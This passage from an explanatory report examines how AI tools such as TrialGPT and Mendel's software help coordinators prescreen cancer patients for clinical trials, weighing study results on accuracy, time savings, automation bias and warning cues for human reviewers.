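The study by Syed and colleagues is much smaller, but it shows the errors on both sides of a threshold. It covered one specialist's patients over a year, 149 people with 308 visits. Two reviewers from a group of three judged each patient's eligibility, and the trial's principal investigator, who was also the patients' specialist, settled disagreements. The system read only the progress note from each visit. With a cut-off score of 2, it found nine of the 11 eligible patients and wrongly flagged three others.

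The two eligible patients it missed both scored about 1.7. The published counts imply the following distribution, assuming the 55 patients chosen for comparison with a human screener were all those who scored 1 or more.

| Total score | Patients | Eligible patients | Share eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 1 to just below 2 | 43 | 2 | 4.7% |
| Below 1 | 94 | 0 | 0% |

The system's score is not a probability, but a hospital could use these counts to convert it into a rough one. If a coordinator reviews only the 12 patients who scored 2 or more, the work takes four hours. The system decides the other 92% of cases alone and gets only 1.5% of them wrong, but those errors discard two eligible patients, 18% of all who are eligible. If the coordinator reviews everyone who scored 1 or more, the work takes about 18 hours, and the system decides only 63% of cases alone but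 discards no eligible patients. The extra 14 hours could find two more eligible patients, at about seven hours each, which is worthwhile for a hospital that values finding each one at 40 hours of coordinator time.

The counts are not enough to determine whether the hospital should also review patients who scored below 1. Finding no eligible patients among 94 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%, which is above the 0.8% threshold in the worked example. Auditing a sample of low-scoring patients over several trials would narrow the range.

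Syed and colleagues suggest that a small change to the threshold could catch the two near misses without lowering specificity. That is possible, but 41 ineligible patients scored between 1 and 2, and a lower threshold would also flag any of them who scored 1.7 or more. A threshold chosen after seeing the answers will usually perform better on those patients than on new ones. The breast pathology study avoided this problem by fixing its thresholds before the prospective test.

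No adjustment of this kind would have caught the wrongly flagged patient with the recent cardiac episode. That patient scored at least 2, in the same range as the nine correct matches. A routing rule that accepted high scores, rejected low ones and sent only middle scores to a person would have accepted this patient without human review. TrialGPT's score measures how well the patient seems to fit the trial, so it rises when the model overlooks an exclusion. The adapted system also does not track how events relate from one visit to the next, which may make recent events harder to judge. Having a person separately check safety exclusions for every flagged patient would have required only 12 reviews here.

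### Comparing the system with the human screener

In the 55-patient subset, the system's sensitivity of 81.8% and the human screener's 36.4% are both based on 11 eligible patients. Each patient changes the sensitivity by nine percentage points, so the system's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 52% to 95%. If the system had found 90 of 110 eligible patients, its sensitivity would be the same but the interval would be about 74% to 88%.

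The two intervals overlap, but the methods may still differ in performance. Because both judged the same 11 patients, a better test counts only the patients whom one method found and the other missed. In the best case for the system, it found all four of the screener's patients and five more. If the two methods were equally good, a five-to-zero split in either direction would happen by chance about 6% of the time. The evidence is weaker if the screener found either of the two patients whom the system missed. The system was probably better than this screener on this trial, but the study is too small to establish that with confidence or to show how much better it was.

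Choosing the subset by the system's own score could have biased the comparison by leaving out eligible patients who scored below 1, which would have hidden the system's worst kind of mistake. All 11 eligible patients scored at least 1, so the system's sensitivity is the same in the subset as in the full group. Its specificity fell from 97.8% to 93.2% because the selection removed 94 patients whom the system had correctly ruled out. The screener also worked on a list with few obvious exclusions, so the 36.4% may not reflect how the same person would do on an ordinary list.

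Syed and colleagues also modelled the time each method takes. They compared 20 minutes of manual review per patient with about four hours of human work to set up the system, which they treated as nearly constant however many patients it screens. For 149 patients, manual review would take about 50 hours and the system about four. This estimate leaves out the time a person needs to check the patients the system flags. Reviewing the 12 flagged charts at 20 minutes each would bring the total to eight hours, still 84% less than manual review.

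The omission matters more as the number of patients grows. If the system flagged the same share of 10,000 patients, checking the roughly 805 flagged would take about 268 hours. The model without follow-up review would still give a total of about four hours. Manual review of all 10,000 would take 3,333 hours, so the saving remains large, but the coordinator's work grows with the number of patients. It would grow faster with a threshold of 1, because the coordinator would review more than a third of them.

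### Asking for the missing fact

A coordinator may not find the answer to an ambiguous case in the chart. Kern cites earlier studies of matching systems in which 20% to 25% of prescreened patients had data too incomplete or ambiguous to classify them definitively. TrialTriage, his design for early cancer trials, emails the investigator to ask for the missing fact. An LLM extracts seven facts from the patient's description and any reply, and fixed rules classify the patient. The system sends a reminder after 24 hours and refers the case for manual review after 48.

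Kern tested it on 90 synthetic patients with pancreatic cancer, each described in two or three sentences. All 90 classifications matched the answer key, but only after he had changed the rules during testing. The original rules recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer", so more than half of the classifications in one set of 30 cases differed from the key. He tried the email exchange on six patients, playing the investigator himself and always answering within a day. Four became eligible, and two stayed ambiguous because he replied that he did not have the information.

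Answering one question about Ruth's radiotherapy takes an investigator much less time than reviewing her chart, and the answer can supply information that isn't in the chart. But there may still be too many questions. If a quarter of the 400 patients in the original search for Ruth's trial were ambiguous, the investigator would receive questions about 100 patients. In TrialTriage, the investigator also approves every final classification, including those of patients classified as not eligible. An investigator who sees only names and classifications is unlikely to notice when the model has confidently misclassified a patient.

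## Checking a suggestion against the patient's record

A coordinator checking a suggestion about Ruth needs the wording of the criterion, the passages the software relied on and access to the rest of her chart. Karim Galil, chief executive of the software company Mendel, described a screen for this kind of check in an interview with Beaney of Clinical Trials Arena. It shows a nurse the patient's actual record and marks passages that may bear on eligibility, and the nurse decides whether they are correct and relevant.

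### One suggestion, step by step

Suppose the software has labelled Ruth "not excluded" on the radiotherapy criterion and cites the letter of 12 June, which records that palliative treatment to her hip ended on 10 June. The coordinator first reads the criterion in the protocol, because a summary could leave out the exception for palliative treatment to bone or the 14-day wait required after it.

The coordinator then opens the letter and reads the text around the cited sentence to confirm that the letter is about Ruth and describes treatment she has had rather than treatment someone planned. The context also shows what abbreviations mean. Galil gives the example of "ER", which can mean the emergency room or the oestrogen receptor, a feature of some breast cancers. A person who reads the whole line is unlikely to confuse them.

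Next, the coordinator looks for later or conflicting entries. Suppose a note of 21 June records that Ruth finished a second course of palliative radiotherapy, this time to her spine, on 20 June. The software quoted the earlier letter accurately, but her last treatment is now only ten days before her planned first dose on 30 June. The criterion excludes her unless the team delays that dose until at least 4 July.

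Some facts may still be missing. If the note doesn't give the reason for the spinal treatment, the coordinator has to ask Ruth's oncologist. How a system handles gaps affects which patients get such follow-up. Cleveland Clinic's *AI can unlock EHR data to determine trial eligibility* describes a system that labelled each criterion "accept", "reject", "borderline" or "missing information". An investigator reviewed patients who met every criterion, and patients who met all but one or two, if those were labelled borderline or missing information. A patient with three missing facts would apparently not be reviewed, even if one phone call could supply all three.

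Finally, the coordinator accepts the suggestion, corrects it or escalates it, and records a reason. For Ruth, the coordinator would change the label to "excluded", cite the note of 21 June and ask the investigator whether to delay the first dose. The reason lets the investigator check the correction without repeating the search. A reason is also useful when the coordinator accepts a suggestion because, unlike a tick, "read all notes since 2 June" shows what the coordinator checked. Corrections can also improve the software's answers. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* cites a study in which manual feedback raised performance from 88.0% to 92.7%.

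### Evidence the software left out

The coordinator could check the letter of 12 June in a minute or so, because the software had already found it. Finding the note of 21 June meant searching the chart without knowing whether there was anything to find. Even when a suggestion has only a few citations and they can be checked quickly, searching for omitted evidence takes longer the larger the chart is.

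Suppose a chart has 120 documents and the software cites one passage for each of 13 criteria. If a coordinator spends 30 seconds on each passage, checking the citations takes six and a half minutes. Skimming all 120 documents at 15 seconds each takes another 30 minutes. Better citations would shorten only the citation check, unless the coordinator trusted the software enough to skip the skimming.

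The search takes longest when a criterion requires that something never happened, as many exclusion criteria do. A single pathology report can show that Ruth's tumour has the right mutation, but the coordinator can't confirm from any one document that she has never had an autoimmune disease. A time limit makes the search easier. To check for radiotherapy in the 28 days before 30 June, the coordinator can concentrate on documents from 2 June onwards and any earlier treatment plans.

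In KevinMD's *AI-enabled clinical data abstraction* (2026), a nurse who prepares data for medical registries writes that abstractors, who extract data from patient charts, spend much of the day searching for details, then checking and rechecking them. The article is about the nurse's team adopting a vendor's AI tool.

People also miss relevant passages. When TrialGPT's developers tested how well it located relevant sentences in short patient notes, its F1 score was 88.6%, and physicians' scores ranged from 86.9% to 91.5%. A coordinator's search of a long chart will therefore also be incomplete, though it may find passages the model missed.

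Very short review times, such as MSK-MATCH's 43 seconds, make sense only if the reviewer does little searching. Massive Bio's *Joint Human and AI Teams Bring Real-Time Trial Matching* says oncologists could sign off in about an hour on the matches from an LLM system that processed 3,804 patients' records. Even if only one patient in 20 had a match, that would allow about 19 seconds per matched patient.

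A second model could help look for conflicting entries. In a study reported by Targeted Oncology (2026), oncology specialists found an average of 47.8% of the errors that researchers had planted in simulated discharge summaries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% and OpenAI's o4-mini-high found 87.8%. A similar check might have flagged the note about Ruth's spine. But finding a planted error in a summary is probably easier than noticing which of many documents matters to a criterion. A coordinator who relied on the second model would also still be trusting a search that nobody had checked.

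### The TrialGPT user study

A small, early study described in *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* suggested that doctors work much faster when they can see a model's answers. Physicians wrote six patient descriptions, three short and three longer, based on anonymised referral requests. Two doctors compared each patient with six cancer trials, making 36 pairs, and had to decide quickly whether to reject the patient or investigate further. For each pair, only one doctor saw TrialGPT's output, and each doctor saw it for half of the pairs.

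The doctors averaged 32.7 and 37.8 seconds per pair with TrialGPT and 57.5 and 65.4 seconds without it, an overall reduction in screening time of 42.6%. The reduction ranged from 35.9% to 51.9% across patients and from 32.4% to 60.2% across trials. Accuracy was 97.2% with TrialGPT (35 of 36 decisions correct) and 91.7% without it (33 of 36), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The consistency across patients and trials is encouraging, but the study had only two readers, and a doctor who doubted TrialGPT's answer could quickly reread the whole patient description. Galil says a cancer patient's record runs to hundreds of pages. The readers saved slightly more time on the longer descriptions (43.5%) than on the short ones (41.0%), but the difference is too small to predict the saving with a full chart.

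### A randomized evaluation on real charts

*Nature Communications* published a much larger test in February 2026. Parikh, who led the study with Likhitha Kolla, describes it in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* as the first randomized trial to evaluate both the accuracy and the time savings of human-AI collaboration in prescreening. Two research coordinators reviewed 356 charts of patients with lung or colorectal cancer, with or without help from Mendel's software.

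According to the abstract of *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, a 2024 interim analysis, the software turned scanned pages into text and looked for 13 common eligibility items, including cancer stage, previous treatment, biomarkers (such as mutations in the tumour) and response to treatment. It combined deep learning with hand-specified logic, so the results may not apply fully to systems built around a general-purpose LLM.

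The researchers randomly assigned the coordinators to review blocks of 20 charts with or without the software's annotations. The design was paired, so the team could compare the two methods on the same charts. Two or three clinicians set the reference standard without knowing which method had produced which answers. The main outcome was the share of the 13 items on which a coordinator's entry matched that standard. Only exact matches counted, according to Syfrah (2024), a copy of the study's registry entry.

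| | Coordinator alone | Coordinator with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim accuracy (74 charts) | 76.7% | 78.7% | 63.5% |
| Interim median time per chart | 43.9 minutes | 34.1 minutes | Not applicable |
| Final accuracy (356 charts) | 71.5% | 76.1% | Below coordinator alone |
| Final time per chart | 37.8 minutes | 37.4 minutes | Not applicable |

The final accuracy figures in the table come from a 2025 conference abstract that Massive Bio summarises, and they match the rounded figures in Parikh's account. The improvement of 4.6 percentage points was statistically significant. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* confirms that the AI alone was less accurate than the human reviewers, so reviewers working with the AI did better than either alone.

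Coordinators recorded an average of about 9.3 of the 13 items per chart correctly without the software and 9.9 with it. That is about three more correct items for every five charts, or roughly one-sixth fewer errors. Even with the software, about three items per chart were wrong. Some of these errors may be due to the exact-match rule, which could count a slightly imprecise entry as wrong even if it would not affect eligibility.

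The study measured whether coordinators recorded facts correctly, not whether they identified the right patients for a particular trial. A wrong cancer stage might rule a patient out of one trial and make no difference to another. According to Winship, Parikh estimates that the improvement could let a busy cancer centre screen 10 to 20 more patients each week. Since the coordinators did not work faster, the extra patients would presumably come from fewer mistakes.

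The study's 356 charts give a fairly precise estimate for these two coordinators but little information about how others would respond to the software. A coordinator who trusted it more might save time but make more errors. The charts came from community oncology practices, and each had at least five documents in Mendel's database, so the study left out patients with the fewest documents. Winship notes that prescreening errors disproportionately affect patients from underrepresented groups, whose records may be more fragmented.

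### Mendel's part in the study

Mendel funded the study and supplied the software and the database the charts came from. DecenTrialz's *Assessing the Performance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Augmented Electronic Health Record (EHR) Data*, another copy of the registry entry, lists Mendel as a collaborating sponsor and the University of Pennsylvania as the lead sponsor. According to Winship, Mendel had no role in the design, data collection, analysis or interpretation. Beaney had earlier described Mendel as conducting the trial with the university, which suggests a larger role.

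Parikh also had a personal financial interest in Mendel. He disclosed stock in the company, an advisory role with it and research funding from it to his institution on the American Society of Clinical Oncology's page for the 2025 abstract, *Effect of human-AI teams on oncology prescreening*.

The randomization and blinded reference standard give some protection against bias, and the published results include several unwelcome to a software company, such as that the AI had low accuracy on its own and did not save time. The team submitted the registry entry in August 2024, a month after the study ended, so the entry cannot show that they chose the main outcome in advance, but the interim abstract had named chart-level accuracy as the primary outcome while the study was under way. Still, before a hospital could rely on the result, another team with no financial ties to the vendor would need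 to repeat it with its own charts.

### Where the software helped and where it did harm

The gains were largest on items that are hard to find but easy to recognise. For biomarkers, accuracy rose from 81% without AI to 91% with it, so the coordinators made fewer than half as many errors. Accuracy on tumour staging also improved. In the interim analysis, the only item with a clear improvement was response to treatment as measured by RECIST, a set of rules for judging from scans whether tumours have shrunk or grown.

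The coordinators were less accurate on ECOG performance status with the software than without it. ECOG is a scale of how well a patient manages everyday activities, from 0 (fully active) to 5 (dead). The coordinators probably did worse because a wrong score is hard to recognise. A doctor may record different scores at different visits, or write that a patient "gets tired on the stairs" without giving a score, so a cited passage can seem to support the wrong answer. A mutation report is easier to check because it usually gives a result that a coordinator can confirm by reading one line.

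Parikh attributes losses of this kind to automation bias. Where the AI was badly wrong, the staff who used it performed worse. He calls the opposite problem confirmation bias. On some items the AI was right but the staff were sceptical, and together they did worse than the AI alone. The overall result of 76.1% therefore includes items on which the coordinators trusted the software too much and items on which they trusted it too little.

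### The time saving that disappeared

In the interim analysis, after 74 of a planned 400 charts, the median review took 9.8 minutes (about 22%) less with the software. The evidence was borderline, with an adjusted p-value of 0.05, but Galil told Beaney that the nurses were "significantly faster". In the final analysis, the difference was 0.4 minutes.

Reviews without AI were about six minutes faster in the final results than in the interim ones, and reviews with AI were about three minutes slower. If the times were simple averages, the 282 later charts would have taken about two minutes longer with AI than without it. This estimate is rough because the interim figures were medians, which cannot be combined in this way. The first 74 charts may have been unusual, the coordinators may have become quicker at reading charts unaided, or they may have started to check the software more carefully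 after seeing its mistakes.

Qian (2026) cites a randomized study of oncology prescreening in which human-AI teams matched the accuracy of manual review and substantially reduced processing time. That description fits the study's interim analysis but not its final one. A hospital that planned its staffing around a 22% time saving would have been short of coordinator time.

### When a pair does better than either alone

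Whether a person improves on a model's answers depends on how often the person corrects its mistakes and how often they overturn answers that were right. Let a be the AI's accuracy, k the share of its right answers that the reviewer keeps, and c the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer replaces with the right one. Then:

accuracy of the pair = a × k + (1 − a) × c

The reviewer and the AI together are right more often than the AI alone if the reviewer corrects more wrong answers than they introduce. This happens when (1 − a) × c > a × (1 − k), where a is the share of answers the AI gets right, c is the share of its wrong answers the reviewer corrects, and k is the share of its right answers the reviewer keeps. In the interim analysis, the AI was right on 63.5% of items and the pair on 78.7%. The coordinators must have corrected about half of the AI's wrong answers if they kept 95%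 of its right ones, or about 42% if they kept them all. We can't tell from the overall percentages which estimate is closer to the truth.

For a person using the AI to do better than the person alone, the AI must also be right on some items the person would have got wrong, and the person must recognise this. If the coordinators' errors and the AI's had been independent in the interim analysis, at least one of them would have been right on about 91% of items. Coordinators working with the AI were right on only 78.7%. Some of the shortfall may be because the coordinators and the AI tended to get the same items wrong. The rest would come from cases where one of them had the right answer but the coordinator chose the wrong one.

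Results like this seem to be common. Qian cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that the team outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed work to the other. Parikh's coordinators worked in the first way, with annotations available as they reviewed the chart.

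The more accurate a model is, the fewer errors a reviewer can correct. Suppose an AI is right on 97% of items and a reviewer corrects half of its errors. Those corrections add 1.5 percentage points, but overturning about 1.5% of the AI's right answers would cancel the gain. If the reviewer overturned 5% of the right answers, accuracy would fall from 97% to about 94%. The same reviewer would have raised the accuracy of the AI in the interim analysis from 63.5% to about 79%.

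Ezekiel Emanuel, a co-author of the trial, has since argued in *JAMA* that AI alone will probably soon provide better care at five cognitive tasks than physicians or physician-AI pairs controlled by the physician. This account of the August 2026 article, which he wrote with colleagues, comes from a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. The trial does not support the prediction, since its software was less accurate than the coordinators, but it is weak evidence against it at most, because the software dates from 2023 and 2024.

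### Why accuracy rose but time did not fall

Parikh attributes the unchanged review time to staff spending less of it finding information and more of it checking the AI's work. He suggests this may help prevent over-reliance. It would also explain the higher accuracy, because the software could point to a biomarker result that the coordinator would have overlooked, while the coordinator still read enough of the chart to catch many of the software's mistakes. The coordinators might instead have read each chart much as they always had and used the annotations as a second opinion. A log of which pages they opened, and for how long, would help distinguish these explanations.

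In the TrialGPT study, the doctors could check an answer against the whole patient description in seconds, so finding evidence faster let them decide faster. With a full chart, a hospital can save a lot of time only if coordinators stop searching parts of it, and how risky this is depends on the criterion. A coordinator could reasonably stop at a clear mutation report, where the software helped most. Stopping at the first cited passage would be riskier for performance status, where the software made the coordinators less accurate, or for a safety exclusion such as a recent heart problem, where one later note can reverse the answer.

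## Why reviewers accept wrong outputs, and what helps

A coordinator who reviews software's answers removes some errors and adds others. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review lowers the total number of errors only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

This is the same condition that decides whether a reviewer and an AI together beat the AI alone, written in terms of errors.

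A reviewer can correct most of a model's errors and still make the results slightly worse overall. Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 60% of those but also overturns 4% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 50 are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 30 of them, leaving 20. The reviewer also overturns 38 of the 950 correct outputs, which brings the total to 58 errors.

This reviewer breaks even when 6.25% of the system's outputs are wrong, so the same person would still reduce errors in a system that is wrong more often. If only 1% of outputs were wrong, review would reduce errors only if the reviewer overturned fewer than about six of every 1,000 correct outputs.

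This count weights all errors equally. If the 1,000 outputs were verdicts that a patient may enrol, review would prevent 30 wrong inclusions and cause 38 wrong exclusions. Review would then be worthwhile if a wrong inclusion does more than about 1.3 times the harm of a wrong exclusion. That is probably true at enrolment, but probably not at prescreening, where the oncologist and the screening tests still follow.

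Emanuel and his co-authors argued in *JAMA* that people who try to correct AI errors are "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as quoted by Medical Economics. According to epocrates, they cite a meta-analysis of 106 human-AI experiments in which pairing people with a model improved results when the people were better than the model and worsened them when the model was better. Two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, and nearly all the underlying data come from simulated tasks. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the head of the American Medical Association answered that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people. That is a reason to keep a doctor responsible, but it does not address whether a doctor's corrections make the results more accurate.

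*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports enough counts to estimate e, d and f. The system it tested, CORA, answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after seeing CORA's answer and sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

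The counts imply that CORA alone was right on 644 of the 736 answers, or 87.5%. If we treat the physicians as CORA's reviewers, e is 12.5%. Their final answer was right in 31 of the 92 cases where CORA was wrong, so d is about 34%, and wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right, so f is about 10%. The physicians did better with CORA than without it, but their final answers were about five percentage points less accurate than CORA's own. The comparison favours CORA, because the researchers used only questions for which its search had found enough evidence and asked the physicians not to look anything up.

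### What automation bias consists of

Algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software's advice, tends to raise f. According to epocrates' summary, the *JAMA* essay reports this aversion in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and finds it strongest among experts. Automation bias lowers d, because people who accept suggestions too readily also accept the wrong ones.

*A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the software didn't prompt them. Ruth's coordinator would make an error of commission by accepting a wrong "not excluded" label, and an error of omission by overlooking Ruth's recent heart problem because the software had marked no passage about it. Checking citations can prevent errors of commission but does little to prevent errors of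 omission.

Carelessness only partly explains why reviewers accept wrong outputs. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 analysis of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, in which Parasuraman and Manzey attributed over-reliance to how people divide limited attention. People skip the check most often when other work competes for their attention. They also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This would fit the coordinators' losses on performance status in Parikh's trial.

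In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across the 25% threshold because the AI disagreed with them. These switches corrected 29 errors and introduced 38. Under time pressure, the experts made harmful switches about as often (in roughly 7% of assessments), but their estimates ended up further from the truth. The researchers had too few cases to test this formally, so the result is only descriptive.

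The same behaviour appears outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

Explanations and sources can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though they are meant to help people catch mistakes. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer. Physicians kept that answer in 23 of 25 cases when no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

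Those groups are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may account for some of the gap. The mechanism is still believable, because a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. In Ruth's chart, a letter that mentions her radiotherapy seems to support any statement about it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easier than doing the task alone. That condition holds for criteria that a mutation report can settle, but not for many exclusion criteria.

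### Why rare errors are harder to notice

A reviewer usually has to decide which doubts are worth pursuing. Suppose the reviewer has some doubt about 60% of wrong outputs and 4% of correct ones. If 20% of outputs are wrong, about 79% of the doubts are justified. If 5% are wrong, 44% are justified. If 1% are wrong, only 13% are justified, and about seven of every eight doubts lead to a search through the chart that finds no error.

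A coordinator whose doubts repeatedly prove unfounded learns to need a stronger reason before reopening a chart, which lowers both f and d. This can be a sensible adjustment, and it may even minimise the total number of errors, but the reviewer then misses a larger share of the few errors that remain. The coordinator also gets little feedback on the wrong answers they accept, since nobody can report the ones that go unnoticed. At an error rate of 1%, a person who reviews 50 outputs a week sees one wrong output every two weeks on average.

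*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how quickly trust can build. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

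Thirty per cent is a far higher error rate than a hospital would accept from software in routine use. Other experiments plant errors in a quarter or half of their cases because they need enough wrong answers to get measurable results. Participants therefore have more chances to become suspicious than a coordinator using a good system. The experiments may overstate the share of errors that reviewers catch in practice, although they also expose reviewers to many more errors.

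### Flawed advice and trained physicians

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether training protects physicians from wrong advice. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written cases). They could use conventional resources, and could consult or ignore prepared recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

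The researchers randomly gave half of the physicians unmodified, error-free recommendations and the other half recommendations with errors planted in three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored it on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

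The average understates the effect of the flawed recommendations, because three of the six recommendations were the same in both groups. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the three flawed vignettes was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If only those participants lost marks, their loss on the flawed vignettes was about 40 points. The losses occurred despite 20 hours of training, more than most hospital staff are likely to get. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

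### Would a colleague's mistake do the same harm?

The protocol for the trial, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), treats the gap between the two groups as a measure of automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. On their view, the physicians might have done just as badly if they had read the same errors in a colleague's referral letter, in which case the result would not be specific to trust in machines.

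A third group could separate the two explanations if it received the same flawed text labeled as an experienced doctor's work. If this group scored as low as physicians who believed the text came from ChatGPT, wrong information would be enough to explain the loss. If physicians did worse under the ChatGPT label, the difference would be automation bias. A group with no advice would also be useful, because the comparison group in Qazi's trial received correct advice. The 14 points therefore combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice.

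Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already compared AI and human labels on advice for a different task, reading chest X-rays. They showed eight X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, with written advice that was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both the radiologists and the other physicians were far less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much.

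This supports Zwaan and her co-authors, with some reservations. A follow-up study with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice and found that physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as AI, so the label can matter. The advice in both studies was also unlike a conversation with a current LLM, which can produce a fluent argument for its answer. The reply seems right as a criticism of what Qazi's trial can prove, because the trial's design does not isolate the effect of the machine.

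The right remedy depends on whether doctors accept wrong outputs because they trust machines or because they tend to follow any advice in front of them, even though the harm to the patient is the same. If the problem is trust in machines, an on-screen warning may be enough. If doctors tend to follow any advice, the hospital has to change what they see and when they see it. A model's mistake can also affect more patients than a colleague's misreading of one letter, because the model may misread a common phrase in every chart that contains it.

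### Accuracy cues and traffic lights

The Lahore group then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They randomized 72 AI-trained physicians, who assessed six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations, while the other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured light with a numerical rating for each recommendation.

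Three LLMs rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average rating set the colour of the light. According to the registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. Physicians shown the light and the accuracy figure scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure.

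The published abstract gives only this average, with no separate result for cases in which the light was wrong. A gain of 20 points on the flawed vignettes and a loss of five on the correct ones would produce about the same average. The researchers also wrote the errors, which may have been easier to detect than errors ChatGPT makes unprompted, since the other models may share those. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, from the same family as the model it was rating.

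A wrong green light could do harm, as CORA's citations suggest. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors without a light, 80% of those marked red and 30% of those marked green. The light then helps only if it marks more than 60% of the errors red. A wrong red light does less harm per case, but there are many more correct outputs to mislabel. Each mislabelled output takes time to check, and the reviewer may overturn a right answer. One user, commenting on a Trip Database (2026) post about a clinical answer tool, wrote that green "denotes safe to proceed". This is a single anecdote, but a busy coordinator could easily read a light the same way.

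Looking at a light takes seconds, so most of the added time goes into the extra checks it prompts. The registry entry lists a planned session of about 75 minutes for both groups, which doesn't show how much time those checks add. The trial used only vignettes, and effects of this kind often shrink in practice. *You can't nudge your way out of a clinical judgment problem*, a blog post by the consultancy Nordic, cites an analysis of 126 trials run by two American nudge units. The average effect in those trials was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals.

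### Consulting the model before or after

A hospital can also change when clinicians see the model's opinion. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) assigned 70 American clinicians to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after forming their own. In both arms, the system could then list where the two opinions agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

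Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion before forming their own and 82% when they saw it afterward. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion, and the AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, clinicians scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the AI's opinion first.

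This seems to contradict the advice to think first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion first. Both results make sense if deference helps when the model is usually right. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their model scored higher than the unaided clinicians, so moving towards its answer usually raised a clinician's score. Their trial measured average performance with a good model, so it provides little evidence about how well either order protects a patient when the model is wrong.

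Even without planted errors, the AI sometimes made clinicians' answers worse. Among clinicians who saw its output after giving their own answers, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The clinicians' diagnoses also influenced the model, although it was instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them and 3% of the time when it had not. If Ruth's oncologist wants an independent second opinion, the software should produce its answer before it receives the oncologist's.

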